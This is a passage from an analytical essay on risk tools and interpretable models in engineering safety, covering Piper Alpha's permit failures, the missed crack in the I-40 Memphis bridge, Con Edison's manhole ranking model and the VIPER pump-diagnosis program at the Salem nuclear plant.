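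The method then compared five possible schedules for 87 walls and 164 posts. The best schedule had a total score of 40.7 and was tied for the shortest, while the worst scored 58.2. The software can also flag periods with high scores, such as about two hours in the fifth schedule when the score reached 1.73. Such a flag would give the engineer the place, the time and the two crews, all of which are easy to check. It would not explain how anyone might get hurt, because the method considers how close people are to each other but does not include hazards.

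Emamialeagha and colleagues had no data on how severe the different kinds of collision would be, so they weighted them all equally, and they warn that other weights would change the results. The winning schedule's rank is fairly secure, because only one other schedule had fewer conflicts of any one type. Those were conflicts between block-laying crews, and they would have to count more than seven times as heavily as the rest for that schedule to win. The order of the three worst schedules is much less secure, since their totals are within three points of each other.

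The validation is limited. The model explained about 96 percent of the variation in 38 squares held back as a test, but these were a random tenth of the squares from the same four walls, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict another wall or another crew. The study compared the schedules only on a computer and had no data on injuries, near misses or close encounters to check the scores against. A direct test would have been to film the site again while the crews followed the chosen schedule and count how often they got in each other's way.

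Rashidi Nasab and colleagues had two industry experts review the model and its high-priority conflicts, and both agreed that these conflicts matched the most dangerous events in the industry. Their agreement is some evidence against false alarms but hardly any about missed dangers, because they judged only the conflicts the model had found.

Sorbi's (2025) doctoral thesis combines a digital building model with a simulation of people and equipment moving around the site. Planners can use the combined model to compare site layouts and schedules before construction begins. Unlike a fixed box, the simulation can represent a worker straying out of the assigned zone, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated workers behave.

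### Piper Alpha: two jobs on one pump

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the disaster most likely began with two maintenance jobs on the same pump that the operators could not easily link to each other.

The platform had two pumps that injected condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the oil export line. Pump B was running while pump A was shut down for maintenance that had not yet started. Under a separate permit, a fitter had removed pump A's pressure relief valve for testing and closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a plate bolted over the end. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), the fitter wanted to put the valve back that evening but suspended the permit until the next day because no lifting equipment was available.

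At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The operators appear to have then started pump A, knowing about its planned maintenance but not about the missing valve. The inquiry estimated that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate escaped through the loose flange in thirty seconds (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). The first explosion followed at about 22:00.

A model based on shared space would very probably have missed the connection. The valve was about eight metres above the pump and 15 metres away from it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers article *Process Safety* places the pumps at the 68-foot level of the platform and the valves in the gas compression module on the deck above. Zones that followed the decks would have separated the two jobs, as would the 2.8-metre circles of the Tehran study. Larger zones might have joined them, but the driver would then have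 been something like "heavy materials at height", referring to the crane lifting the valve. The obvious response would have been to keep people out from under the lift, which would not have addressed the open pipe.

Concurrency would have failed too, because nobody was working on the pump or the valve at 21:45 and both permits were suspended. The 2023 formula would therefore have given a score of zero. The danger came from the condition in which the fitter had left the pipe. Restarting pump A made it deadly, but the restart was not on any schedule because it was a response to a breakdown. CHASTE's broader idea of a loss-of-control event could cover a leaking flange, but only if the knowledge base contained that event and somebody entered the restart beforehand.

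A model based on shared equipment would need different information:

- Each permit would have to name the piece of equipment it affects, using the same identifiers as the plant's drawings.
- The tool would need a map of the pipework, showing that this relief valve belongs to pump A and that starting the pump puts pressure on the flange.
- Removing the valve would have to change the recorded state of the plant until somebody had refitted and tested it. Suspending the permit for the night could not clear the entry.
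- The check would have to run whenever an operator wanted to start equipment, planned or not.

With these in place, the tool needs only a simple rule that no pump may be started while any part connected to it is missing or untested. Like the strength calculation for Willow Island, this rule does not require data on past accidents.

The paper system on Piper Alpha lacked these links. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the Cullen report, records that neither permit referred to the other. Macleod and Richardson add that the safety office filed suspended permits by trade, not location. Both permits needed to be filed under "pump A", because the valve and the pump were on different levels and filing by location might not have been enough either.

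The driver on the operators' screen could have read "pump A: relief valve removed, flange not leak-tested". Operators had time to check the first half. The flange was not readily visible from the pump, but somebody could have gone up one level and looked. Looking would not have shown whether the bolts were tight enough, which required a pressure or leak test. An operator who confirmed that the valve was missing would therefore have had to leave the pump off, even though production depended on getting it running.

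Such a tool would have relied on the platform's bad records. The Center for Chemical Process Safety describes supervisors who left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over, and operations staff who often didn't inspect the job before suspending a permit. A permit for the valve did exist, so the tool would have had the crucial record if somebody had entered it correctly, but it would have had no record of a job done without a permit.

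SPE's article argues that the disaster would not have happened if the crew had positively isolated the pump, for example by inserting a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe. Macleod and Richardson explain that nobody had locked the isolation valves on Piper Alpha, and operators could open them from a local panel once they had reconnected the air supply. An equipment model could have flagged the missing spade that afternoon, with hours left to fit one. Once fitted, the spade would have kept condensate away from the flange even if the night shift never looked at the screen.

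## Inspection gaps: the crack in the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis

Inspectors examined the Hernando de Soto Bridge in Memphis, Tennessee, every year from 2016 to 2020, and none of them reported a crack that eventually cut through more than half of a main girder. On Piper Alpha, by contrast, the fitter had left a permit showing that the valve was missing.

The bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi on two steel arches, each 900 feet long. Each side of the road has a *tie girder*, a hollow steel box that holds the ends of the arch together. If a girder breaks, engineers expect the whole span to fall.

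On 11 May 2021, Michael Baker International inspectors checking the cables that hold up the road noticed a fracture in a tie girder. They called 911, and the authorities closed the bridge within hours (UALR Public Radio, *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge*, 2022). In the forensic report by WJE, which also studied Willow Island, Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, 2021) calculate that the bridge's own weight was putting about 88,000 psi on the remaining steel, up from 40,000 psi before the crack. Full design traffic would have added roughly 17,000 psi, and the thinner plates yield at about 110,000 psi.

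### Five years of clean reports

| Date | Evidence of the crack | Inspection result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A kayaker's photograph appears to show it | Annual inspection did not report it |
| May 2019 | Drone video shows it | Inspectors were looking at the cables and upper bridge |
| September 2019 | A cruise passenger had photographed it in July | No problems reported with the tie girders |
| September 2020 | Still there | No problems reported with the tie girders |
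| May 2021 | Fracture through the side and top of the girder | Found during a check of the cables |

The 120-page report from September 2020 recorded rust, worn grout and a crack less than an inch and a half long, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. It also noted that nearby construction had kept the inspectors from seeing the whole bridge. The Associated Press's *ARDOT* (2021) reports that the federal bridge inventory for 2020 listed the bridge as "fair" with its primary elements sound.

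The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT), which ran the inspections, fired the lead inspector, who had been responsible for that part of the bridge every year except 2018. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports his claim that it was unsafe to move the inspection vehicle's arm along the outside of the girder, where he could have got within arm's length of the steel. His manager replied that this was standard practice and that he had done it himself when a colleague operated the arm. If the inspector's account is right, he was not close enough to the weld to inspect it properly, yet he reported no problems.

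The failure went beyond one man's negligence. A different inspector, new to that part of the bridge, missed the crack in 2018. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, ARDOT's own review found that managers had not acted adequately on colleagues' concerns about the lead inspector and had kept sending him to the same spans. The inspection reports didn't show who had inspected which section, or when. An unverified photograph from 2014 also appears to show the crack. The fired inspector first worked on the bridge in 2016, so if the photograph is genuine, earlier inspectors missed the crack too.

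### A defect older than the bridge

Santosuosso and colleagues traced the fracture to repairs the fabricator made to a weld before the bridge opened in 1973. Hydrogen in the weld metal produced two cracks there, probably within hours. One was nearly seven inches long, and the other was eight inches long and went almost all the way through a plate 1⅜ inches thick.

The investigators found no sign of fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. Instead, the crack advanced in three sudden jumps, probably when cold weather had tightened the girder and traffic was heavy. The first jump left the outer face intact, so even a careful inspector looking at the outside of the girder would have seen nothing until the second jump broke through. *Non-Destructive Evaluation of Fracture Critical Members Fabricated from AASHTO M244 Grade 100* (2022), a set of slides from the Federal Highway Administration,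 dates the second jump to "sometime before 2016". The third came after the 2019 drone video.

An ultrasonic test, which picks up echoes from flaws inside the steel, could have found the cracks much earlier. Tennessee's transport department had one done in 1982. The testers found a one-inch flaw in this weld and classed it as an acceptable amount of slag, a residue of welding. They missed the two large cracks a few inches away. The head of the department's structures division told UALR Public Radio that the repair had made the weld wider than the testers knew, so they probably scanned too narrow a strip.

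That test may also have prevented a better one. In 2011, after inspectors found cracks in a similar bridge at Louisville, the federal agency advised states to test welds in this type of steel unless they had already done so. The Memphis bridge had a test on file, and ARDOT's spokesman later said that the federal advice had not required another. *Non-Destructive Testing of Fracture Critical Members Fabricated from AASHTO M244 Grade 100* (Kalla, 2021) made testing compulsory after the Memphis fracture but still exempted welds with documented verification. States must report the month and year of each test, but the date does not show whether the testers scanned the whole weld.

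### What a clean inspection is worth

A tool can detect an overdue inspection by comparing dates. In May 2021 the last annual inspection of the Memphis bridge was eight months old, so no inspection was overdue. The gap was that inspectors had missed the crack, which a tool cannot detect from dates.

Engineers describe this second gap with the *probability of detection*, the chance *d* that an inspection finds a crack that is there. Let *p* be the chance that a weld is cracked before anyone inspects it. An inspector can report a clean weld because it is cracked and the inspector misses the crack, which has probability p(1 − d), or because it is sound, which has probability 1 − p if inspectors never raise false alarms. The two add up to 1 − pd, so the chance of a crack after a clean report is

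p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 2% of welds are cracked (p = 2%) and inspectors find 80% of the cracked ones (d = 0.8), a weld with a clean report has about a 0.4% chance of being cracked. Out of 1,000 welds, 20 are cracked and the inspectors find 16, which leaves four cracked welds among the 984 with clean reports. If nobody looked at the weld, d is 0 and the chance stays at 2%, but the record may look the same.

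The 2% is realistic for this bridge. After the closure, crews tested about 500 welds by ultrasound, and Kalla reports that 12 besides the fractured one had hydrogen cracks. Visual inspection could not have detected those 12, so its d for them was zero, however careful the inspector was. Elsewhere p can be much higher. *NDE and Remediation Plans for T-1 Steel Members* (Stith, 2025) presents results from five Kentucky crossings with the same type of steel. They add up to 217 flaws beyond the acceptable limit in 2,218 welds, or about one for every ten welds, though the flaws may not all be cracks. If p were 10%, a clean inspection with d = 0.8 would still leave a 2.2% chance of a crack, slightly higher than the 2% for an uninspected weld at Memphis.

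The figure for one weld can also make a bridge look safer than it is. If 500 welds each have a 0.4% chance of a missed crack, the bridge will have two missed cracks on average, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. Most such cracks are harmless. Santosuosso and colleagues thought another major fracture at Memphis was highly unlikely, because the other cracks were shallow and had not grown in nearly five decades.

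Repeated inspections should make it much less likely that a crack is missed. If d = 0.8 for each inspection and the inspections are independent, the chance of missing a visible crack five years in a row is about one in 3,000. Inspectors at Memphis did miss the crack five years in a row, so either d was far below 0.8 or several of the misses had the same cause.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inspection routine never reaches a particular weld, and that otherwise d is 0.8. After five clean reports, the chance of a crack is still about 0.2%. A tool that treated the five inspections as independent would put it at less than 0.001%, about 300 times lower. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that nobody looked at the weld, and a sixth report from the same routine would hardly reduce it. This is a good argument for rotating inspectors, one of the changes that ARDOT's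 director presented to Arkansas legislators (Tudor, 2021, *Highway Commission Review & Advisory Subcommittee*).

### Grading the inspection as well as the defect

*Risk-based inspection* sets the timing and method of inspections by the likelihood and consequences of failure. API 581, the American Petroleum Institute's risk-based inspection method for refineries and chemical plants, grades each past inspection from A ("highly effective") to E ("ineffective") by how likely it was to reveal the equipment's true condition. Grade A corresponds to 80–100% confidence, grade C to 40–60%, and grade E to less than 20%. The grade depends on the technique, the type of damage and how much of the equipment the inspectors covered. A better grade lowers the calculated chance of failure more, and an E barely lowers it.

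API 581 also lets two inspections of one grade count as one of the next grade up. This rule is about right if the two inspections miss cracks independently, since two that each find 70% of cracks would together find 91%. But it overstates what the inspections would find if both inspectors stood in the same place and couldn't see the same weld.

The grade is an assumption. The 1982 test would probably have earned a good one, because nobody knew that the weld was wider than the drawings implied. Naming the technique isn't enough to settle its d either. According to the FHWA slides, the bridge welding code sets no minimum performance qualification for the people who do the testing. *Recommendations to Account for Acoustic Dissimilarities in Steel Ultrasonic Weld Inspection* (Hartmann, 2024) recommends extra steps to make ultrasonic results credible.

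*NSTM Hands-On Inspection Interval Assessment* describes a risk model that sets how often inspectors should examine critical steel bridge members up close. It scores features that make brittle fracture more likely and leaves one item to the engineer's discretion. Such a model can shorten the interval for a bridge like the one at Memphis, but annual inspections there had already missed the crack, and inspecting twice a year with the same routine would have missed it too.

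### The low rating that nobody opens

A maintenance tool working from these records in late 2020 would very likely have rated the weld low-risk. If it showed drivers only for flags, the engineer would have seen nothing. Had the tool printed its reasons anyway, they might have been:

- Annual inspection completed September 2020
- No defects reported in the tie girder
- Ultrasonic test 1982: one flaw, acceptable

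All three accurately describe the record, and an engineer could confirm them in minutes. The third might have prompted a useful question, because the only test of the weld's interior was 38 years old. The steel was also a type with a known history of cracking, and the fabricator had welded it before the industry adopted modern controls against hydrogen.

When an inspection misses a crack, the clean report lowers the risk rating, and the low rating leaves no one with a reason to question the report. If the tool also schedules inspections by risk, the low rating may delay the next chance to find it.

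One remedy is to show the drivers and the age of the data for every rating, high or low. But at two minutes a weld, an engineer would need about 17 hours to review 500 welds, and most people would soon start to skim. The tool could narrow the list by calculating each rating twice, once as usual and once with d set to zero for the latest inspection. If a rating is low only because of a clean report, the tool would show the engineer that report as a driver, along with the method, the inspector's name and any close-up photograph. At Memphis, this test alone might still have selected hundreds of welds in the tie girders, so the tool would need to put those with the weakest evidence first.

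Reviewing a sample of the low ratings takes less work than reviewing them all, but it is much better at catching skipped inspections than at finding rare cracks. If one weld in 500 has a dangerous crack, a random sample of 25 has only a 5% chance of including it. If inspectors are skipping one weld in ten, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped weld. To recognize a skipped weld, the reviewers need some proof that an inspector was there, such as a dated close-up photo of each weld. ARDOT's reports would have failed this check because they didn't even record who had inspected which section.

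Reviewers can also re-examine images they already have. The 2019 drone video showed the crack two years before anyone acted on it, but Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process* explains that the crew was filming to inspect the cables and the upper part of the bridge. Running image-recognition software on such footage would cost little compared with sending a crew back, though somebody would have to tell cracks from stains and shadows.

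Ultrasonic testing is the most expensive of these remedies and the only one that could have found the Memphis cracks while they were still hidden. Crews need access to every weld, and a sensitive test finds many flaws that would never have caused trouble. In Kentucky, engineers had to decide what to do about each of the 217. But the Memphis repairs and follow-up inspections cost about $10 million, and the Arkansas Trucking Association estimated that detours cost at least $2.4 million a day, or around $200 million over the closure. Santosuosso and colleagues recommend an ultrasonic test about every ten years alongside the regular close-up inspections. That expense seems modest, given that the girder's failure could drop the span.

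### Models that learn from inspection records

These gaps also affect models that forecast bridge condition. In 2026 the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) described one that Maryam Bostani developed at the engineering firm HDR. It learns from the federal inventory, forecasts each bridge's condition and lets users compare repair strategies, but engineers at HDR make the final decisions. Much of the early work was cleaning the data. A bridge's identification number sometimes changes, so Bostani wrote programs that match other details and join the fragments into one history. Without that step, an old bridge could look like a new one.

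Stevens Institute of Technology's *Safer Bridges, Through Smarter AI* presents a model in which Kaijian Liu and Nora El-Gohary combined inventory ratings with traffic counts, weather records and the text of inspection reports. They added these sources because the ratings leave out specific defects and repairs. In a test on more than 2,600 bridges in Washington state, the model was correct about 90% of the time.

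The text accompanying a rating would help where an inspector saw a defect but the rating didn't show it. This happened at the Sherman Minton Bridge in Louisville. Inspectors first documented cracking in 1981, but FHWA (2011) found that officials had classified and treated the inspection findings inappropriately. The text would not have helped at Memphis, because the crack wasn't in the inspection reports.

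Testing such a model against past records doesn't expose the problem either. Bostani withheld the most recent five to ten years of data and compared the model's forecasts with them. This soundly tests whether a model can predict the next recorded rating, but a model that forecast "fair" for Memphis in 2020 would have been marked correct even though the girder was already cracked. As with the surviving lifts at Willow Island, a near miss goes into the record as a good result. Neither published description of these models mentions a correction for defects that inspectors overlooked.

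Missing entries can mislead in ways that are harder to notice. BridgeLookup's *I40 over Miss Rvr CR Ci ST Rr*, a web page that republishes inventory data for the Memphis bridge, lists the date of the last inspection as "823". This is probably August 2023, or 0823 with the leading zero dropped. A program might reject the value, or treat it as missing and substitute a typical date. In the second case, the engineer would see an invented inspection age among the reasons for the risk rating.

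Filling in a missing condition is riskier. If inspectors couldn't see part of a bridge, as happened in 2020, a program that copies the previous year's "no defects" records that part as inspected and clean. The record should read "not seen", and the tool should set d to zero for that part, leave its risk unchanged, and show the engineer the date someone last saw it up close.

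## Ranking manholes in New York: engineers correct a model they can read

In 2004, Columbia University and New York's electricity company, Con Edison, began a project to rank manholes by their risk of fire, explosion or serious smoke, so that crews could inspect and repair the riskiest ones first. Like the bridge models, the project's model learned from records that nobody had designed for prediction, but here the engineers could read the model and correct it. By 2010, the ranking was helping to set repair priorities, according to *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010).

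The danger comes from low-voltage cables under the street. Their insulation decays over years until current leaks out and the insulation burns, giving off gas that can explode under a solid cover. Manhattan has about 53,000 manholes and more than 21,000 miles of underground cable, so Con Edison couldn't replace everything. The decay is slow, so an engineer planning inspections has weeks to question a rating, whereas an engineer at Willow Island would have had two hours.

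### Turning tickets into data

When someone reports smoke or flickering lights, a Con Edison dispatcher types notes on a "trouble ticket" while directing the repair. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes a database of more than 150,000 tickets, full of shorthand and misspelled street names. Dispatchers wrote "service box", a type of small manhole, in at least 38 ways.

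The Columbia researchers could not read the tickets at first and did not trust them. Steve Ierome, an experienced Con Edison engineer, thought they were worth the effort because past incidents, even minor ones, would show where the local network was weak. Past incidents did become some of the strongest predictors, along with the number and age of the cables.

To place each incident, software extracted the manhole's number from the ticket's text and looked up the street address on a map. It kept the match only if the manhole was within 200 metres of the address. It was harder to judge how serious an incident had been. Each ticket carried a code for the type of trouble, but the codes did not agree well with the labels that engineers gave a set of tickets by hand. The free text was a better guide. For example, a long ticket suggested a big repair, and a mention of cable sizes suggested that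 the crew had replaced a cable.

The cable records came from the accounting department, and the first attempt to link them to manholes matched only about half. The researchers raised this to about three-quarters by correcting spelling and location codes, and by choosing the nearest manhole when several were possible. About 5% of the matched cables were then too long to be real, which helped the researchers find more errors. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues conclude that this cleaning mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

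### A score that adds up

The ranking model gives each manhole a score, which is a weighted sum:

f(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

Each x is a *feature*, a fact about the manhole expressed as a number, and each λ is a weight that the algorithm learns from past years. One feature is the number of serious events that started in the manhole. Another is the number of its service cables from the 1930s, and a third is 1 if the cover has vents and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers developed hundreds of features, chosen to be meaningful to Con Edison's engineers.

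The training features describe each manhole before a given year, and the label records whether it had a serious event during that year. The project started with a prediction window of about 60 days because the engineers expected that to work, but the early data could not support such short forecasts.

The algorithm, called the P-Norm Push, chooses the weights that minimise

R = Σₖ ( Σᵢ e^−(f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)) )ᵖ

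Here i runs over the manholes that had a serious event and k over those that did not. The inner sum is large when a manhole k without a serious event scores higher than manholes that had one. Raising the sum to the power p makes the worst of these mistakes dominate. If the inner sum is 2 for one such manhole k and 1 for another, the first counts twice as much with p = 1 and 16 times as much with p = 4. The algorithm therefore gives the most weight to errors near the top of the list, where the crews will go first.

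### The blind test in the Bronx

The researchers ranked all 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using Columbia's database, which had nothing from 2009 and only part of 2008. Con Edison then tested the ranking against the fires and explosions of 2009, which the researchers could not have seen.

| Part of the list | Manholes | Manholes with a serious event in 2009 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 1 in 340 |
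| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 1 in 1,361 |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 1 in 2,721 |

A random list would have put about two of the 18 events in the top tenth, and the chance of getting eight or more by luck is less than one in 5,000. The ranking clearly contained information, but how much is less certain, because with so few events the true share in the top tenth could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

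Even in the top tenth of the ranking, 2,713 manholes had no fire or explosion that year, so an engineer who opens a highly ranked manhole and finds nothing wrong learns almost nothing about whether the model works. The rating is also relative, since there is always a top tenth, however safe or dangerous the network becomes.

AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), which covers a talk by Cynthia Rudin, reports that acting on the top tenth could prevent up to 44% of events. This maximum assumes that every visit prevents the event. Rudin and colleagues estimated in 2014 that urgent repairs in Manhattan reduced the rate of all events, serious or not, by 25% among the 5,000 most vulnerable manholes. If repairs in the Bronx had worked equally well, they would have prevented about two of the 18 events.

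### The report card

Con Edison wanted a model that was intuitive as well as accurate. The researchers built a tool that gathered the data on any one manhole into a few tables, which the engineers nicknamed the "report card". Before that, studying a single manhole took several days and still left gaps, according to *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009).

The 2014 paper includes an example for a service box in Chinatown, with identifying details changed. Rudin and colleagues would have recommended the box for early inspection.

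| Part of the card | Entries | What an engineer might question |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | 14 tickets from 1996 to 2009, with this box as the source of the trouble in 10 | Tickets on 10 and 11 September 2009 may describe one incident |
| Inspections | Five, of which four recorded or recommended repairs | Three took place within a day of a smoking-manhole ticket, so they may repeat the same evidence |
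| Cables | Eight entries with dates from 1931 to 2004, one of them undated | Whether these cables are still in the box |

These drivers are good in that an engineer can check them by looking up the ticket or lifting the cover. The specimen doesn't list weights, though, so the engineer can't tell whether the smoke in 2009 or the cables from 1931 raised the rank more. Since the score is a sum, the tool could have shown the points from each feature, as the table for the roof crew and the column pour does.

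Radeva and colleagues used the cards to remove outliers and falsely predictive features, and to assess the model's quality. The outliers matter because data errors rise to the top of a ranking. Suppose 500 of 50,000 manholes really have a long history of incidents, and faulty matching gives another 250 a history that belongs to their neighbours. Then 0.5% of the records are wrong, but a third of the top 750 manholes are there by mistake. An engineer who reads the cards for the first few dozen manholes will soon notice the errors.

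Manholes ranked too low are much harder to find this way. A manhole drops down the list if its incidents were assigned to a neighbour or its tickets failed the 200-metre check. As with the cracked weld at Memphis, nobody has a reason to question the low rating.

Engineers could also estimate a manhole's vulnerability from the card and compare their estimate with the model's. This comparison can't replace a blind test, because the engineers and the model may agree on the same mistake. But it was a useful addition, since there were only 18 events a year to test against.

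### The neutral cables

Manholes with a high share of neutral cables, the grounded cables that do not normally carry the supply current, had more often had serious events. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues explain that crews replaced cables after a serious event and often put in more neutrals. The cable table was a recent snapshot, so it showed the manhole after the repair. The share of neutrals was therefore not predictive, though it looked that way in the data.

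An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that neutrals do not change the risk, and that 200 of 1,000 manholes have many neutrals at the start of the year. Ten manholes catch fire, two with many neutrals and eight with few. Crews then add neutrals to six of those eight before somebody exports the cable table.

| Cable records used | Neutrals | Manholes | Fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
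| Start of the year | Many | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Start of the year | Few | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| After the repairs | Many | 206 | 8 | 3.9% |
| After the repairs | Few | 794 | 2 | 0.25% |

A feature with no predictive value appears to raise the risk about 15-fold. Testing the model on held-back manholes would not expose the error, because their cable records come from the same snapshot. A blind test on the following year would show that the model did worse than expected, but not which feature caused the shortfall. Meanwhile, crews following the model's rankings would go back to manholes that other crews had just repaired.

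"High share of neutral cables" would also have passed most of the checks an engineer might make on a driver. The model would have used it, and anyone who lifted the cover could have counted the neutrals and confirmed it. Rejecting it required knowing what crews do after a fire and when the accounting department's table was made. A readable model helps by showing the feature and its weight to people who may know such things, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will object. An engineer from another company might find "many neutrals" a plausible hazard.

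The wider project, which also ranked high-voltage cables called feeders, had a similar problem with time zones. Some databases didn't make clear which one they used, so the consequences of a failure could appear to come before it, and some models made perfect predictions for the wrong reason. A modest improvement from neutral cables might not arouse the suspicion that perfect predictions do.

### What Con Edison did with the ranking

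The ranking helped direct a manhole inspection programme that Con Edison had begun in 2004. By 2013 inspectors had visited every manhole at least once. The collaboration also helped with a plan to replace solid covers with vented ones, which let gas escape. T&D World's *Con Edison Secures Safety of Underground System* gives the example of an intersection with three manholes, where venting the middle one was enough because ducts connected it to the other two. Con Edison used this reasoning to avoid 15,865 immediate replacements in Manhattan.

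The yearly chance of a serious event at a manhole fell from 1.58% to 0.74% after crews fitted a vented cover. The vents may not explain all of that drop. If crews tended to vent a manhole soon after an incident, its record would probably have improved the next year without the new cover.

Two Con Edison managers, one of them a co-author of the 2014 paper, described the company's later approach in T&D World's *Manhole Safety* (2019). They wrote that the defects found in more than 14 years of inspections were "not highly predictive" of events. This seems inconsistent with the 25% benefit from urgent repairs that the 2014 paper estimated by matching repaired manholes with similar unrepaired ones. The managers give no figures, so the extent of the conflict is unclear. But inspection results fill a whole section of the report card, and an engineer reading the card might easily have given them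 too much weight.

By 2019 the company was choosing which cables to replace by type, such as aluminium cables and old copper ones with neoprene jackets. It had also installed more than 3,600 monitors that measure heat and combustible gas, and 750 latched covers that stay attached in an explosion. The managers do not mention the ranking in their account. Con Edison (2026) says that it selects investments across its system by each piece of equipment's age, performance history and demand, all of which an engineer can look up.

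### The case for a model that is its own explanation

According to AIhub, the project shaped Rudin's thinking about machine learning, and more powerful methods turned out to be less effective than an interpretable process. She later argued against explaining black boxes on the grounds that a separate explanation must sometimes differ from the model, because if it always matched, it could replace the model. A weighted sum with every term printed, like the score for the roof crew, avoids this problem because the explanation is the model. An engineer who finds that a ticket counted toward one manhole belongs to its neighbor can subtract the ticket's points and see where the first manhole would rank.

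This holds only from the features onwards. By 2014 the project was sorting its tickets with a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between classes, and it used thousands of variables. So a driver such as "three serious events" might be readable but depend on a classifier nobody could follow in full. The engineer can check the classification by reading the three tickets, which is a good reason to keep the original text easily available.

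Having hundreds of features also makes a model harder to read. Each feature is easy to understand alone, but several may count nearly the same thing, such as all past events and past serious events. The algorithm can divide the weight between them in many ways and produce almost the same ranking, so a small weight doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

Critics of interpretable models worry most about accuracy. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues found that changing the algorithm often gained little compared with improving the data or reformulating the problem. This is plausible for records this messy, though the researchers favoured simple models. The Bronx test was also too small to settle the question, since an opaque model that caught ten events instead of eight might just have been lucky. The case also cannot show how a weighted sum would compare with newer opaque methods, including neural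 networks pretrained on many artificial tables. A utility could find out by giving both kinds of model the same cleaned data and comparing their lists over several years. If the opaque model were clearly more accurate, the engineers would have to decide whether the extra events it caught were worth losing the ability to trace a bad record. For data like Con Edison's, they should require a large improvement in accuracy before switching, because the people reading the interpretable model were also finding errors in its data.

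A second objection is that readable features can still be proxies, as the neutral cables were. Ticket length is another proxy, used for the seriousness of an incident, but some dispatchers may write more than others. Engineers can notice such a proxy more easily in an interpretable model, but that doesn't make it a cause.

The objection that experts will reject true but unfamiliar patterns is the hardest to test here. Con Edison's demand for an intuitive model created that risk. Its engineers had a mixed record of predictions. Ierome was right about the tickets, but many of his colleagues doubted that anyone could predict manhole events. The engineers did accept some unwelcome results. The company used to stress its feeders with high direct-current voltage so that weak parts would fail under controlled conditions. When the researchers found that the tested feeders did no better than comparable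 untested ones, Con Edison changed the test.

None of this shows whether the engineers ever removed a useful feature, because the blind test covered only the features they kept. The remedy is to list the features that experts remove, with their reasons, and to run the next blind test both with and without them. For the neutral cables, this would require saving a dated copy of the cable table before the test year begins. If a high share of neutrals still predicted fires in that year, the engineers' explanation would be incomplete, and the feature should be reconsidered.

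## Pump diagnosis at two nuclear plants: reasons calculated after the prediction

*VIPER* is a program that diagnoses equipment faults in nuclear power plants. Idaho National Laboratory developed it with PSEG Nuclear, which operates the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. Unlike the model that ranked Con Edison's manholes, which the company's engineers could read, VIPER's models are too complicated to follow, and the program calculates the reasons for a prediction after making it.

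VIPER monitors the circulating water system, which cools the condensers where steam from the turbines turns back into water. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) classifies this system as non-safety-related, which means the plant does not rely on it to shut down the reactor safely or contain radiation. A missed fault mainly costs money, although the plant has to shut down if more than half the pumps are unavailable.

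Salem draws its water straight from the Delaware River, along with grass, debris and marine life that clog the waterboxes, the chambers that feed the condenser tubes. This fouling is one of the plant's most common faults. The 2023 dataset from Salem has 174,413 hourly records of healthy operation and 46,286 of fouling, but only 502 of a faulty diffuser, the part of a pump that turns the water's speed into pressure.

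### One diagnosis, three models

VIPER runs three models on the same readings: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a neural network and a support vector model. Each gives a condition and a confidence, and the program reports the condition with the most votes. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, present four test cases in which they knew the pump's true condition. The models agreed on two and split on the others:

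| True condition | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser fault | Correct; main factor: bearing temperature | Correct; main factor: differential temperature | Said fouling; main factor: differential temperature |
| Fouling | Wrong; main factor: differential temperature | Correct; main factor: differential temperature | Wrong; main factor: differential temperature |

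In the first split case, the engineer sees a diagnosis of "diffuser fault", reached by two votes to one. The next panel shows the reasons, which VIPER calculates with LIME. The random forest relied most on the temperature of one of the motor's bearings, which was between 90.56 and 107.91°F. The neural network reached the same diagnosis, but gave its largest attribution to the differential temperature (how much the river water warms as it passes through the condenser). That reading counted against a diffuser fault, but the other readings together outweighed it.

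Two models therefore gave the same correct answer for different reasons. In the second split case, all three models had the same main factor but their diagnoses differed, and the majority diagnosis was wrong. Agreement on the main factor is evidently a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

Another panel compares the readings with past data. The differential temperature was unusually high, which suggested a fault but didn't identify it, since fouling also raises this reading. The bearing temperature was between those typical of healthy and fouled pumps, in a range where past diffuser faults were concentrated. This explains the random forest's reason, but 502 hourly records cover only three weeks of operation. Bearing temperature can change with the weather and the load, so the model may have learned how warm a bearing happened to be during those weeks.

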